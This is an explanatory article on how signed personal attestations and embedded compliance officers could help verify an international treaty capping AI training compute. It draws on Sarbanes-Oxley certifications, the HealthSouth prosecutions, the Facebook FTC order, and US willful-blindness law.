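# Personal attestations and embedded compliance officers at AI developers

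## What are personal attestations and embedded compliance officers, and why would an AI agreement need them?

A personal attestation is a signed statement by a named person that certain facts are true, with a legal penalty for that person (the signer) if it is false. An attestation that a law or order requires at set times goes by the name of certification. The chief executives of US public companies, for example, sign one with each financial report under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. An embedded compliance officer, or embedded officer, is an employee whose legal duties include checking the employer and reporting to an outside authority, or refusing to sign for it. No agreement to limit AI development uses either device yet. (Engineers also use "attestation" for a chip's cryptographic report of its own location or software. That is a different thing: a personal attestation has a human being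 behind it who can go to prison.)

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training an AI model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that chips perform during training. It would also require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Suppose the United States, China and other states agree to these rules, and a company tells the verifier, the state or international body that checks compliance, that it has not exceeded the 10^24 limit.

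The verifier can inspect the data centers it knows about, but it will not know about all of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. In a search limited to large sites, Epoch identified the buildings that house 15 percent of the chips.

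Satellites reliably pick out data centers above about 10 megawatts, which is roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but a forbidden training run needs far fewer. According to figures from Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so 1,000 would take about twelve days, and they say it is unclear whether anyone could find even a site with 1,000 chips. Detection gets harder if the agreement also bans some kinds of research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports an estimate that developers worked out around half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, but the people who ran the experiments would know about them.

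### Verification that relies on people

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the think tank RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI development. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, taps on the data that passes between chips, and sensors that measure things like power draw. The other three rely on personnel, and on how hard it is to get a large group to collude without a leak.

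Of the three, whistleblower programs have been worked out in the most detail. A hotline may be useless to a researcher whose government watches her and may have bugged her computer, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the company regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier has secured. Every visit can last the same amount of time, so that employees who report something don't stand out. During the visit, the employee could read the company's declarations that concern her work, on a screen that neither the company's representative nor the verifier's can see. An employee who knows of no violation may still know a fact that contradicts a declaration. For example, an engineer who kept a cluster busy throughout March will notice if the company has declared it idle that month.

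In interviews, the verifier questions employees within a narrow, agreed scope and listens for slips and inconsistencies. The interviewees can agree on a lie beforehand, but they all have to tell it convincingly. National intelligence work (human sources, intercepted communications, hacking) needs no cooperation from the company or its government. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspectors.

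Personal attestations and embedded compliance officers require no new hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rated whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible in under a year, but expected the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed to need years of research and development first. People also make technical checks harder to cheat, because a state that wants to fool a monitoring chip needs staff to find a flaw in it, tamper with it or slip a compromised design into the factory, and any of those staff could reveal the cheating.

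The contributor lists in developers' technical papers give a rough idea of how many people could talk about a large training project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini, of whom the developers mark 85, 222 and 712 respectively as core contributors. The companies do not define a contributor consistently, and the lists probably leave out many people who could report something, such as data center crews and suppliers' staff. Scher and colleagues give newer counts of 470 for GPT-5 and, for three Chinese models, 199 (DeepSeek-V3), 177 (Qwen3) and 168 (Kimi K2). If the Chinese lists are at all comparable with the American ones, a verifier looking at a Chinese project would have fewer people to hear from.

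Who would know depends on the violation. Baker and colleagues sort it roughly like this:

| Violation | Employees who would have information |
| --- | --- |
| The company declares a training run or deployment but describes it falsely | Researchers and engineers on the project; executives, managers and officials who ordered or coordinated the violation; specialists who defeat the technical checks |
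| The company secretly uses a data center that the verifier knows about | All of the above, plus engineers on a permitted project altered as cover, and staff who manage or oversee the computing cluster |
| The company or state hides a data center altogether | All of the above, plus construction, maintenance and security crews, suppliers of chips and energy, and finance, procurement and legal staff |

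The knowledge is scattered among different people. For example, an electrician may know that a building exists but not what it is for, and a researcher may know about a run but not where the chips are. The hidden data center has the most potential witnesses, but many of them work for other firms.

Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three personnel-based methods unclear. The headcounts above come from projects that companies were proud of, so they should not reassure anyone too much. A violator would choose a small team, vet it and keep it under surveillance, and perhaps every member would be loyal enough to lie. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also describe evasion through secrecy and a small organization. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a smaller facility employs fewer people and so leaves fewer traces, which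 means that the sites satellites miss also have the fewest witnesses.

Automation further reduces the number of people involved. Baker and colleagues expect some humans to remain as leaders, data center staff and overseers even if AI systems take over the engineering. Scher thinks AI systems will likely do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement enters into force. An executive who authorizes a forbidden run might then be one of very few people who know what it is. That is a reason to ask executives in particular for attestations, since waiting for one of them to volunteer the information seems unreliable.

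### What a signature and an officer add

A personal attestation requires an employee to sign a fixed statement on a set date, whether or not anybody suspects anything, and makes it a crime to lie. By contrast, a whistleblower chooses whether and when to speak, and an interviewee answers whatever an inspector thinks to ask. An employee who knows of a forbidden run and keeps quiet has usually committed no crime by the silence alone. If she has to sign an attestation, she must either lie and commit a crime or decline, which gives the verifier a missing signature to ask about. Resigning the week before does not help her much, provided that the verifier keeps a list of who signed last time.

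Baker and colleagues do not list attestation as a separate mechanism, but their whistleblower design is close to it. An employee who reads a declaration and confirms it to the verifier does most of what a signer does, though without the signature and the penalty.

Scher includes personal attestations among 28 ways to verify a ban on certain AI research. Under his "multi-party compliance attestations", several independent employees, for instance five or more from different divisions, would each periodically attest that no restricted research is active or planned. He takes Sarbanes-Oxley as the model. Spreading the signatures across divisions makes sense because a chief executive may honestly not know what one cluster did in March, while the person who runs it must know. A violator would also have to corrupt or deceive several people instead of one.

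He is not very enthusiastic about attestations. In his informal weighing of costs and benefits, they rank sixth of twelve measures for declared organizations, behind AI-assisted review of the company's code and full-time auditors from the verifier. He writes that they are cheap but would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. This seems right for a covert state project, which would not put its staff on any list of signers. The case for attestations is better for another group he describes, established companies that the authorities know and that mostly obey the law. A signature could do some good there even when nobody intends to lie, because a careful person who could go to prison for signing a false statement will find out whether it is true.

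Attestations also depend on the other methods, because a signer faces no penalty for a false statement until somebody exposes it, probably a whistleblower, an inspector or a spy. The signature then makes the case simpler to prosecute. Prosecutors have to show that the statement was false and that the signer had the state of mind the law requires, but not who ordered the run or how the company divided responsibility for it.

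The signer may look into the facts four times a year, so an embedded officer checks them continually between signatures, with access to the records and the staff. Unlike a whistleblower, who can choose whether to report a known violation, the officer has a duty to report it and breaches that duty by staying silent. For this to work, the officer needs a refusal right, which is legal protection for declining to sign or approve something. The obvious weakness is that the company still pays the officer's salary and decides on promotions.

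Embedded evaluators work for an outside body and have continuing access inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two short pilots in 2026, at Anthropic and at OpenAI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would similarly let the United States and China place their own auditors in high-risk organizations. Under the arrangements that *Embedded Assessments* recommends, evaluators get access on terms agreed with the developer and take serious concerns first to the company's own board or oversight body. An embedded compliance officer, by contrast, owes a duty to an outside authority by law, and the company cannot negotiate it away.

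### The crimes behind a false signature

The crime a signer commits by lying depends on the country and on the form of the statement. US federal law is a reasonable reference point because Scher uses an American statute as a model and several of the largest developers are American.

A person commits perjury by willfully making a material statement under oath that they do not believe is true. "Material" means capable of influencing the decision at hand. A written declaration signed "under penalty of perjury" generally counts as well. Making a false statement is a separate crime that requires no oath and covers anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. Either crime ordinarily carries up to five years in prison.

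Both crimes have gaps that matter for an AI agreement. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a businessman whether he had ever had an account in a Swiss bank. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, and did not mention that he had had a personal account too. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a literally true answer is not perjury, however misleading. A signer who swears that "no run in our data centers exceeded the limit" may likewise be safe if the run took place on rented chips.

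The other gap is that the false-statement law might not cover a lie told directly to an international inspectorate, because the law protects the US government. An agreement would have to either require each state to make such lies a crime or send the attestations through a national authority, the domestic office that collects declarations and passes them to the treaty body.

The mental element of an offense is what a person must have known or intended to be convicted of it. In each example below, a signer states that her company ran no training above 10^24 FLOP, when it did.

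| Mental element | What the prosecutor must prove | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | Only that the statement was false | She checked every log, but a subordinate had forged one |
| Recklessness | That she was aware of a serious risk that it was false and signed anyway | An engineer warned her that one cluster's logs were missing, and she did not follow it up |
| Knowledge | That she knew it was false | She had seen the record of the run |
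| Willfulness | Usually, that she also knew that her conduct was unlawful | She had seen the record, and counsel had told her that signing would be a crime |

(Courts read "willfully" differently from one statute to another, so the last row is the common meaning and not a universal one.)

Strict liability would be the easiest standard to prove, but it could send a careful executive to prison for somebody else's forgery, and a sensible person would probably refuse a job that required signing on those terms. Legislatures also rarely attach long sentences to strict liability crimes. A willfulness standard is much easier for signers to accept, but it requires prosecutors to prove what an executive believed on the day she signed. On a project with hundreds of contributors, an executive can often avoid learning about a training run by leaving the details to people a few levels below her, and real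 ignorance is a defense if the crime requires knowledge.

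## What does an executive sign under Sarbanes-Oxley, and what happens if it is false?

Enron, a Texas energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships that its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had set up. Jeffrey Skilling, who had resigned as chief executive that August, told Congress he had believed the company was financially sound when he left. Kenneth Lay, the chairman, said Fastow had deceived him. In June 2002 WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments, which made its profits look larger. Bernard Ebbers, its former chief executive, later told a jury that he knew little about accounting and had left it to his finance chief.

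Before the summer of 2002, corporate officers had to sign their company's filings, but their signatures did not certify that the contents were accurate, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Field Guidance on New Criminal Authorities Enacted in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2002). That summer, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of the 947 largest public companies to certify their recent reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President Bush signed on July 30, made certification permanent and extended it to all public companies. Sections 302 and 906 of the Act each require a separate certification.

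### The section 302 certification

The chief executive and the finance chief each sign the section 302 certification with every quarterly and annual report. The Act, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, lists six items:

| What the signer certifies | Limited to what the signer knows? |
| --- | --- |
| 1. She has reviewed the report | No |
| 2. It contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and omits nothing that would make it misleading | Yes |
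| 3. The financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results | Yes |
| 4. The signing officers are responsible for the company's internal controls, designed them so that material information reaches the signers, evaluated them within the past 90 days and reported their conclusions | No |
| 5. They have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls | No |
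| 6. The report discloses any significant change in the controls since the evaluation | No |

(The SEC has since revised the wording, and officers now evaluate the controls as of the end of the reporting period.)

The second and third items include the qualifier "based on the officer's knowledge". A chief executive whose staff deceived her has not signed a false statement in those two items, so if she certified only those, Lay's excuse would still work. The fourth item makes the excuse harder to use, because if subordinates ran a fraud for years without her knowledge, the controls she says she designed to keep her informed probably did not work.

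This applies fairly directly to AI. Suppose an executive swears that, to her knowledge, no training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP. To show that she lied, a verifier has to find out what she knew. If she also swears that the company logs every run on every cluster and that she tested the logging last month, the verifier can check that statement without finding out what she knew.

The SEC implemented section 302 within a month. Under its *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), signers may not change the wording, even in ways that seem inconsequential, so lawyers cannot add qualifiers. The rule also gives "fairly present" a wider meaning than compliance with accounting standards. A company that follows every standard but still gives investors a misleading picture has not met the requirement.

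The SEC let each company decide how to evaluate its controls, and recommended only that companies set up a committee to decide what they need to disclose. It expected the certification to add about five hours of work to a foreign company's annual report, for reading the report and thinking critically about it. That might be enough for an executive with a good control system, but no one could learn from five hours of reading whether a computing cluster had run a forbidden job.

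Section 302 has no criminal penalty of its own. The SEC can bring a civil case over a false certification, and both the SEC and private investors can sue for fraud.

### Section 906 and what prosecutors must prove

Congress put the prison terms in section 906, now section 1350 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The same two executives certify, in a written statement that accompanies the report, that it fully complies with the securities law's reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects. The statement has no knowledge qualifier, but the crime requires knowledge:

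- An executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.
- An executive who does so willfully, with the same knowledge, faces up to 20 years and up to $5 million.

An executive who carelessly signs a false certification commits neither crime. The executive whose engineer warned her about missing logs would not be guilty under a law modeled on section 906 unless a court found that her failure to follow up was willful blindness, which courts can treat as knowledge.

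The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama was the first court to rule on whether section 906 is constitutional, in *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*. Scrushy, the former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, argued in 2004 that the section's higher tier was too vague to be constitutional. Prosecutors replied that it was narrow because they would have to prove that he knew the report contained materially false information, falsely certified it, knew the law forbade this, and specifically intended to break the law. Judge Karon Bowdre accepted this as a fair summary and let the charges stand.

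Her opinion is not entirely consistent, because in another passage she says "willfully" means that the executive signed intentionally and not by accident. Hardly anyone signs a financial report by accident, so on that reading the two tiers would be nearly the same crime with different penalties. Joseph Biden, then a senator and the main author of section 906, noted in the Congressional Record (2003) that courts had read "willful" in the older securities law to require only that a person meant to do the act. The drafters of an AI attestation could avoid this confusion by defining "willfully".

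They would also have less legal history to draw on. Scrushy had also called "fairly presents" and "in all material respects" vague, and Bowdre answered that auditors and courts had used such terms for decades. There is no comparable body of cases on what counts as a training run. A numerical limit such as 10^24 FLOP would help, but a ban on certain kinds of research would be more open to Scrushy's argument.

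Refusing to sign can also be a crime. In a December 2002 letter to Biden, reprinted in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Biden, 2003), the Justice Department wrote that it could prosecute executives who willfully failed to file the section 906 certification. The letter gives the maximum sentence as 10 years, although the Act had already raised it to 20. On this reading, an executive who knows that a report is false can correct it or resign, but she cannot stay in the job and refuse to sign.

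That rule makes sense if the main worry is that executives will dodge responsibility. It would be a bad rule for an AI agreement, because the verifier can learn from a refusal where to look. It would be better to make refusal lawful and require the company to report it at once.

### The HealthSouth case

HealthSouth, based in Birmingham, Alabama, ran rehabilitation and surgery centers and claimed about 1,600 locations. The U.S. Department of Justice's charges in *United States of America v. Weston L. Smith* describe how its staff inflated profits. Executives compared the true quarterly results with what Wall Street expected and called the difference "the gap" or "the hole". Accounting staff then met to fill it with false entries, which they called "the dirt". They varied the amounts between facilities so the auditors would not notice a pattern, and kept each false addition to property and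 equipment below the size the auditors usually questioned. By the second quarter of 2002, they had overstated the company's assets by about $1.5 billion.

Smith had been finance chief for about a year when the Act took effect, and that quarter's report was the first he would have to certify. On August 5, six days after Bush signed the Act, he told his colleague Bill Owens that he could not sign it and was quitting, according to Owens's testimony in the Los Angeles Times' *HealthSouth's Alleged Coverup Detailed*. Owens testified that he and Scrushy then worked out a plan to keep Smith. They would end the fraud, blame the fall in earnings on new Medicare rules, and split the company in two, with Smith in charge of finance at the surgical half, where the accounts were clean. Owens explained the plan to Smith, who met Scrushy the next day and agreed to sign.

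Smith testified that he had balked because of the new law's long prison terms, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ex-Finance Chief Says Scrushy Intimidated*. He also said Scrushy had told him they had all ridden in together in the same pickup truck and would all ride out in it.

Smith signed on August 14. Seven months later he became the first of 15 HealthSouth executives to plead guilty. His plea covered one count of false certification, in the lower, "knowing" tier, as well as conspiracy and filing a false report. Prosecutors asked for five years and the judge gave him 27 months and ordered him to forfeit $1.5 million, as JURIST reported in *HealthSouth whistle-blower sentenced to 27 months in prison, $1.5 million fine* (2005). It was the heaviest sentence in the case at that point, even though prosecutors described Smith as the first person to come forward, according to *Former HealthSouth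 CFO Gets 27 Months*. (Owens later got five years.)

The threat of prison did affect Smith, but only for about a day. He had helped with the fraud for years, and he tried to leave within a week of the Act becoming law. By then he was already guilty of enough that quitting would not have protected him, and the people he talked to before signing were the ones who needed his signature. A signer at an AI company would be better placed if attestations began before any violation, and if she could take her doubts to an officer who did not answer to the chief executive.

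Prosecutors charged Scrushy under the higher, "willful" tier. He was the first chief executive to face charges under the Act, and five former finance chiefs testified against him. His lawyers said that these aides had run the fraud and lied to him for years to earn promotions and raises. According to the Los Angeles Times article *CFO Grilled at Scrushy Trial*, a defense lawyer accused Smith during cross-examination of faking tears on the stand.

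In June 2005, after a four-month trial and three weeks of deliberation, the jury found Scrushy not guilty on all 36 charges, as PBS reported in *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*. Lawyers interviewed for The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* did not think the verdict showed much about section 906 itself. One said the jurors would naturally have convicted Scrushy of false certification too if they had believed he knew about the fraud. Another blamed the number of charges, which gave the jury a 37-page verdict form.

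They are probably right, but this is not very comforting, because the signature does not seem to have made the difference in the cases against Scrushy, Ebbers, Lay and Skilling. Scrushy's certification established that he had vouched for the accounts, but hardly anyone disputed that. It did not help to show what he knew, which was the central question at his trial. Juries convicted Ebbers in 2005, and Lay and Skilling in 2006, under ordinary fraud laws. All three had left their posts before the Act existed, so they had never signed one of its certifications.

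Scrushy did worse in civil cases, where the standard of proof is lower. In 2007 he agreed to pay $81 million to settle with the SEC. In 2009 an Alabama judge found that he had known of the fraud and ordered him to pay shareholders about $2.9 billion.

### The record since HealthSouth

Section 906 prosecutions have been rare, though an exact count is hard to find. Four years after the Act, Madigan found in *SOX* that only a handful of cases over violations of it had reached court. Later convictions include that of Brian Block, the former finance chief of the real estate company American Realty Capital Properties, who had made up figures to hide an error in the company's earnings. In 2017 a New York jury found him guilty on two counts of false certification, along with securities fraud, conspiracy and false filings. As at HealthSouth, prosecutors had added the certification counts to a fraud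 case. Block was sentenced to 18 months in prison.

Civil enforcement follows the same pattern. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) examined two decades of SEC cases over section 302 certifications and found that enforcement against the chief executives and finance chiefs of S&P 500 companies was "nearly nonexistent". Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also titled *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), reports that the SEC brought fewer than two dozen certification cases against executives from 2020 to 2024, mostly at small companies. The SEC filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 alone, according to the same summary.

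On one reading, section 302 covers negligence as well as deliberate lies, so the SEC could bring cases without proving what a signer knew. The SEC has never brought a case solely for negligent certification, and it has apparently brought only one solely for knowing misconduct in certification. In nearly every other case, it added the certification claim to a fraud claim.

Steinberg and Steinberg call this a deliberate policy choice and a failure. A more charitable explanation for part of it may be that large companies have more lawyers and better controls, so their executives sign fewer false reports. The count of cases cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but it does show that an executive at a large company runs very little risk of a case over the certification itself.

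Prosecutors enforcing an AI agreement might not have a fraud claim to rely on. If a state makes it a crime to exceed the training limit, they can charge the violation and add the false attestation. If the law punishes only the company for the violation, or the agreement restricts research in ways that are hard to write into a criminal statute, the false attestation might be the only charge available against a person. Sarbanes-Oxley provides very little experience with such cases.

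The Act also contains a penalty that does not depend on what the signer knew. Under section 304, when misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay their bonuses and their profits from selling company stock for the twelve months after the company first issued the faulty report. The section does not specify whose misconduct, and a federal appeals court held in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016) that it need not be the executive's own. This is close to strict liability, which is much easier to justify when the penalty is a year's bonus than when it is prison. Because executives can lose money when someone else at their company cheats, they have a reason to look for cheating even if they are sure that no prosecutor could prove what they knew.

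### Certifications beyond financial reports

In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, applied the idea of personal certification to privacy. It had accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking an earlier order by deceiving users about who could see their data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new 20-year order, which a court approved in April 2020. The order requires Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify to the FTC every quarter that the company's privacy program complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with the order as a whole. The company's designated compliance officers must independently make the same certifications. Anyone who certifies falsely risks civil and criminal penalties.

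The order also prevents Zuckerberg from firing a compliance officer who refuses to sign. An independent privacy committee of the board approves the officers' appointment, and only that committee can remove them. Section 302 has no such protection, and at HealthSouth, Scrushy would have chosen Smith's replacement as finance chief.

The Facebook order is closer than Sarbanes-Oxley to what an AI agreement would need, because it combines personal attestations with embedded officers in a single company. Meta is also an AI developer, so the head of at least one developer already certifies facts about how his engineers build products, as well as about his company's finances.

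There is little evidence on whether the certifications work. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had not fully complied with the order and proposed to tighten it. Zuckerberg had presumably been certifying compliance for about three years by then, but the FTC made its allegations only against the company. No case against him or a compliance officer over a certification has become public. Shareholders separately claimed in a Delaware lawsuit that the directors had overpaid the FTC to keep it from naming Zuckerberg personally. The defendants settled in July 2025, on the second day of trial, so no court ruled on the claim. The order is due to run until 2040.

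The Justice Department began requiring certifications from compliance officers in 2022, under a policy announced that March by Kenneth Polite, the head of its Criminal Division and a former chief compliance officer. A company that settles a criminal case usually promises to improve its compliance program over a few years. Under the policy, prosecutors consider requiring both the chief executive and the chief compliance officer to certify at the end of that period that the program is reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect further violations. Glencore, a Swiss mining and commodities company, was the first to accept this requirement, when it pleaded guilty to foreign bribery in May 2022. A signer who lies can be prosecuted under the ordinary false-statement law.

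Polite said he wanted to give compliance officers more influence, because a company that needs their signature has to show them the records. Many compliance officers worried they would instead take the blame for other people's misconduct. Both could be true, because an officer who must sign has a good argument for demanding access but is also a convenient defendant if the chief executive can say he relied on her.

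The Justice Department can stop requiring compliance-officer certifications whenever its leaders change their minds, whereas Congress would have to repeal sections 302 and 906, both still in force in 2026, to end the certifications they require. In May 2025 the Criminal Division told prosecutors to keep new settlements to three years in most cases and to review existing ones for early termination. Nobody appears to have faced charges over a compliance-officer certification so far, but this is weak evidence either way, because most signers do not certify anything until a settlement ends, and the oldest of these settlements date only from 2022.

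## How can a signer avoid knowing the truth?

Section 906 does not punish an executive who honestly did not know that a report was false. But an executive who would rather not know can arrange to be told little, and an outsider may not be able to distinguish that executive from an honest one whose staff leave things out.

### One attestation, four wordings

Suppose a company used 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP on a training run in March, above the draft treaty's limit of 10^24, and its chief executive signs an attestation in April. Suppose also that it is a crime to make a false attestation knowingly, and that courts count willful blindness as knowledge. Whether she is guilty depends on the wording and on what she knew and did:

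| Wording | She knew about the run | She thought it likely and made sure not to find out | She never asked | She asked carefully and her staff lied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No training run exceeded the limit" | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| "To my knowledge, no training run exceeded the limit" | Guilty | Probably guilty, though she can argue that the statement was true | Not guilty | Not guilty |
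| "After reasonable inquiry, I know of no training run that exceeded the limit" | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty, because she knows she made no inquiry | Not guilty |
| "The company logs every training run, and I had the logging tested this quarter" | Not guilty, if the company logged the run and she had the logging tested | Guilty if she avoided learning about a gap in the logs | Guilty if she never ordered the test | Not guilty |

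The absolute wording and "to my knowledge" give nearly the same results here, because the crime itself requires knowledge. Under strict liability, however, the absolute statement would make her guilty in all four situations, while the qualified one would still be true if she did not know about the run. A knowledge qualifier can therefore restore the defense of ignorance even where the legislature meant to remove it.

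California's perjury law treats an unqualified statement of something the signer does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement she knows to be false. An executive who signs an unqualified statement there under penalty of perjury, without asking anyone whether it is true, may be unable to plead ignorance. The federal perjury statute has no such clause.

If an attestation must be made "after reasonable inquiry", the signer also attests to what she did before signing, which she always knows. Operators of large sources of air pollution in the United States already certify their compliance in similar words. The weak point is the word "reasonable", because an executive who emailed her deputies and got reassuring answers will say that this was enough, and prosecutors would have to show that she knew it wasn't. That would be easier if the law listed the required steps, such as reading the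 usage logs of every cluster.

A statement about controls is the easiest of the four to check, but it should not be used alone. An executive who ordered the forbidden run herself could truthfully sign such a statement if the company logged the run and she had the logging tested.

### How a warning gets lost on the way up

Many public companies use sub-certification, in which subordinates sign statements that a more senior signer relies on. Sarbanes-Oxley does not require this, but it is a natural response to section 302, since the chief executive and finance chief must vouch for controls that they do not operate. At an AI developer it might work like this:

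1. The engineer in charge of a cluster signs a statement about what ran on it.
2. A team lead reads the statements from several engineers and signs one for the team.
3. A vice president reads the team leads' statements and signs one for the division.
4. The chief executive reads the vice presidents' statements and signs the attestation that goes to the verifier.

The paper trail lets an investigator who discovers a forbidden run work down the chain and find out who first signed something false. The chain also puts more people at risk, including engineers who cannot plausibly claim they didn't know what ran on their own clusters.

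The trouble is that each person summarizes. Suppose the engineer finds a gap in the logs that hides the run:

| Signer | Statement | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | "The logs for cluster 7 are missing for March 3 to 18. All 1,000 chips were busy, and I could not find out who was using them." | Nothing |
| Team lead | "The logs for cluster 7 are incomplete for part of March. We have not traced all of the usage." | Every chip was busy for sixteen days |
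| Vice president | "One cluster had a logging problem in March, which we have fixed. My division knows of no run above the limit." | Nobody knows what ran on the cluster |
| Chief executive | "To my knowledge, no training run exceeded the limit." | The logging problem |

If the chips are H100s, a thousand of them need about twelve days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the engineer's statement should alarm anyone who does the arithmetic. By the time it reaches the chief executive, it describes a minor technical fault that somebody has already fixed. Nobody in the chain has told a literal lie, so the rule in *Bronston* would probably protect them all from a perjury charge. Nobody needed a bad motive either, because a vice president with forty statements to read has to shorten them.

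The chief executive can now say that she asked everyone responsible, they all signed, and she had no reason to doubt them. This good-faith defense is reasonable in principle, and US food and drug law has a version of it. The statute the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) protected a dealer who received goods in good faith with a signed guaranty that they were not adulterated or misbranded. The guaranty had to include the supplier's name and address, so the authorities knew who had vouched for the goods. Sub-certifications, however, are often only internal company documents. If signing a false one carries no penalty of its own, the chief executive gains a defense while her subordinates take on little of the risk.

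Good-faith reliance is also harder to claim after a warning. In *United States v. Park* (1975), available from Justia, the government prosecuted John Park, the president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, after inspectors found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse. Park testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". Prosecutors then asked him about a letter the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had sent him in 1970 about similar conditions in Philadelphia, and he admitted that mostly the same people handled sanitation in both cities. The Supreme Court held that the jury could hear about the letter because it showed that Park was on notice that he could not rely on his system of delegation.

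A verifier could use this by writing to the chief executive personally each time it finds a gap in the records. A company could also prevent most of the softening by attaching every lower-level statement, unedited, to the final attestation. The verifier could then read the engineer's words even if the chief executive didn't.

### When deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge

The modern American law of willful blindness owes a lot to *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a Ninth Circuit drug case. The defendant had driven into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment in the car. He testified that he did not know the marijuana was there. Some evidence suggested that he was lying, while other evidence suggested that he knew about the compartment, had good reason to think it held marijuana, and deliberately avoided making sure.

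The trial judge told the jury it could convict Jewell even if he was not aware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance was entirely the result of "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The appeals court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are not completely certain of. It also worried about what smugglers would do if such ignorance were a defense, since many couriers could truthfully testify that they had never looked.

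Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on that court, dissented. He imagined a child in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may intend to carry it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs. The jury instruction in *Jewell* omitted both this requirement and the rule that jurors must acquit if Jewell actually believed there were no drugs in the car.

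The Supreme Court set out a test that includes the high-probability requirement in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied everything but the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where SEB's products carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying that the design did not infringe any of the patents he had found.

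SEB could win only if Pentalpha knew about the patent. The Court held that willful blindness would be enough, and that it has two requirements:

- The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
- The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The lawyer's letter counted against Pentalpha because the Court could think of no reason for John Sham, its chief executive, not to tell the lawyer about the copying except to be able to deny knowledge later. A chief executive would be in a similar position if she collected sub-certifications from every division except the one she was worried about, or if she asked a vice president to sign for a cluster without passing on what she had heard about it.

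Recklessness and negligence do not meet this test. A reckless person can ignore a risk that is well short of a high probability, and she may do nothing to avoid the facts beyond failing to look for them. A negligent person should have known of the risk but did not. The lower court had ruled against Pentalpha for "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk", and the Supreme Court rejected both parts of that standard. It wanted to limit willful blindness to people who "can almost be said to have actually known" the facts. This limit seems right for a crime that requires knowledge and carries up to 20 years in prison. A legislature that wants to imprison reckless signers can write "recklessly" into the statute.

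Suppose the engineer's warning about cluster 7 reaches the chief executive and she signs anyway. If she thinks broken logging software is the more likely explanation, she does not believe a forbidden run is highly probable, so she is reckless at most. If she thinks somebody probably broke the limit and tells the engineer to stop looking, she is willfully blind. The case is harder if she suspects a forbidden run but never opens the follow-up report.

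The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance* covers a defendant who "deliberately avoided learning the truth", but not one who was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". According to its comment, prosecutors need not prove that the defendant's motive for avoiding the truth was to have a defense. That helps them a little, but they still have to convince a jury that the signer left a report unopened on purpose.

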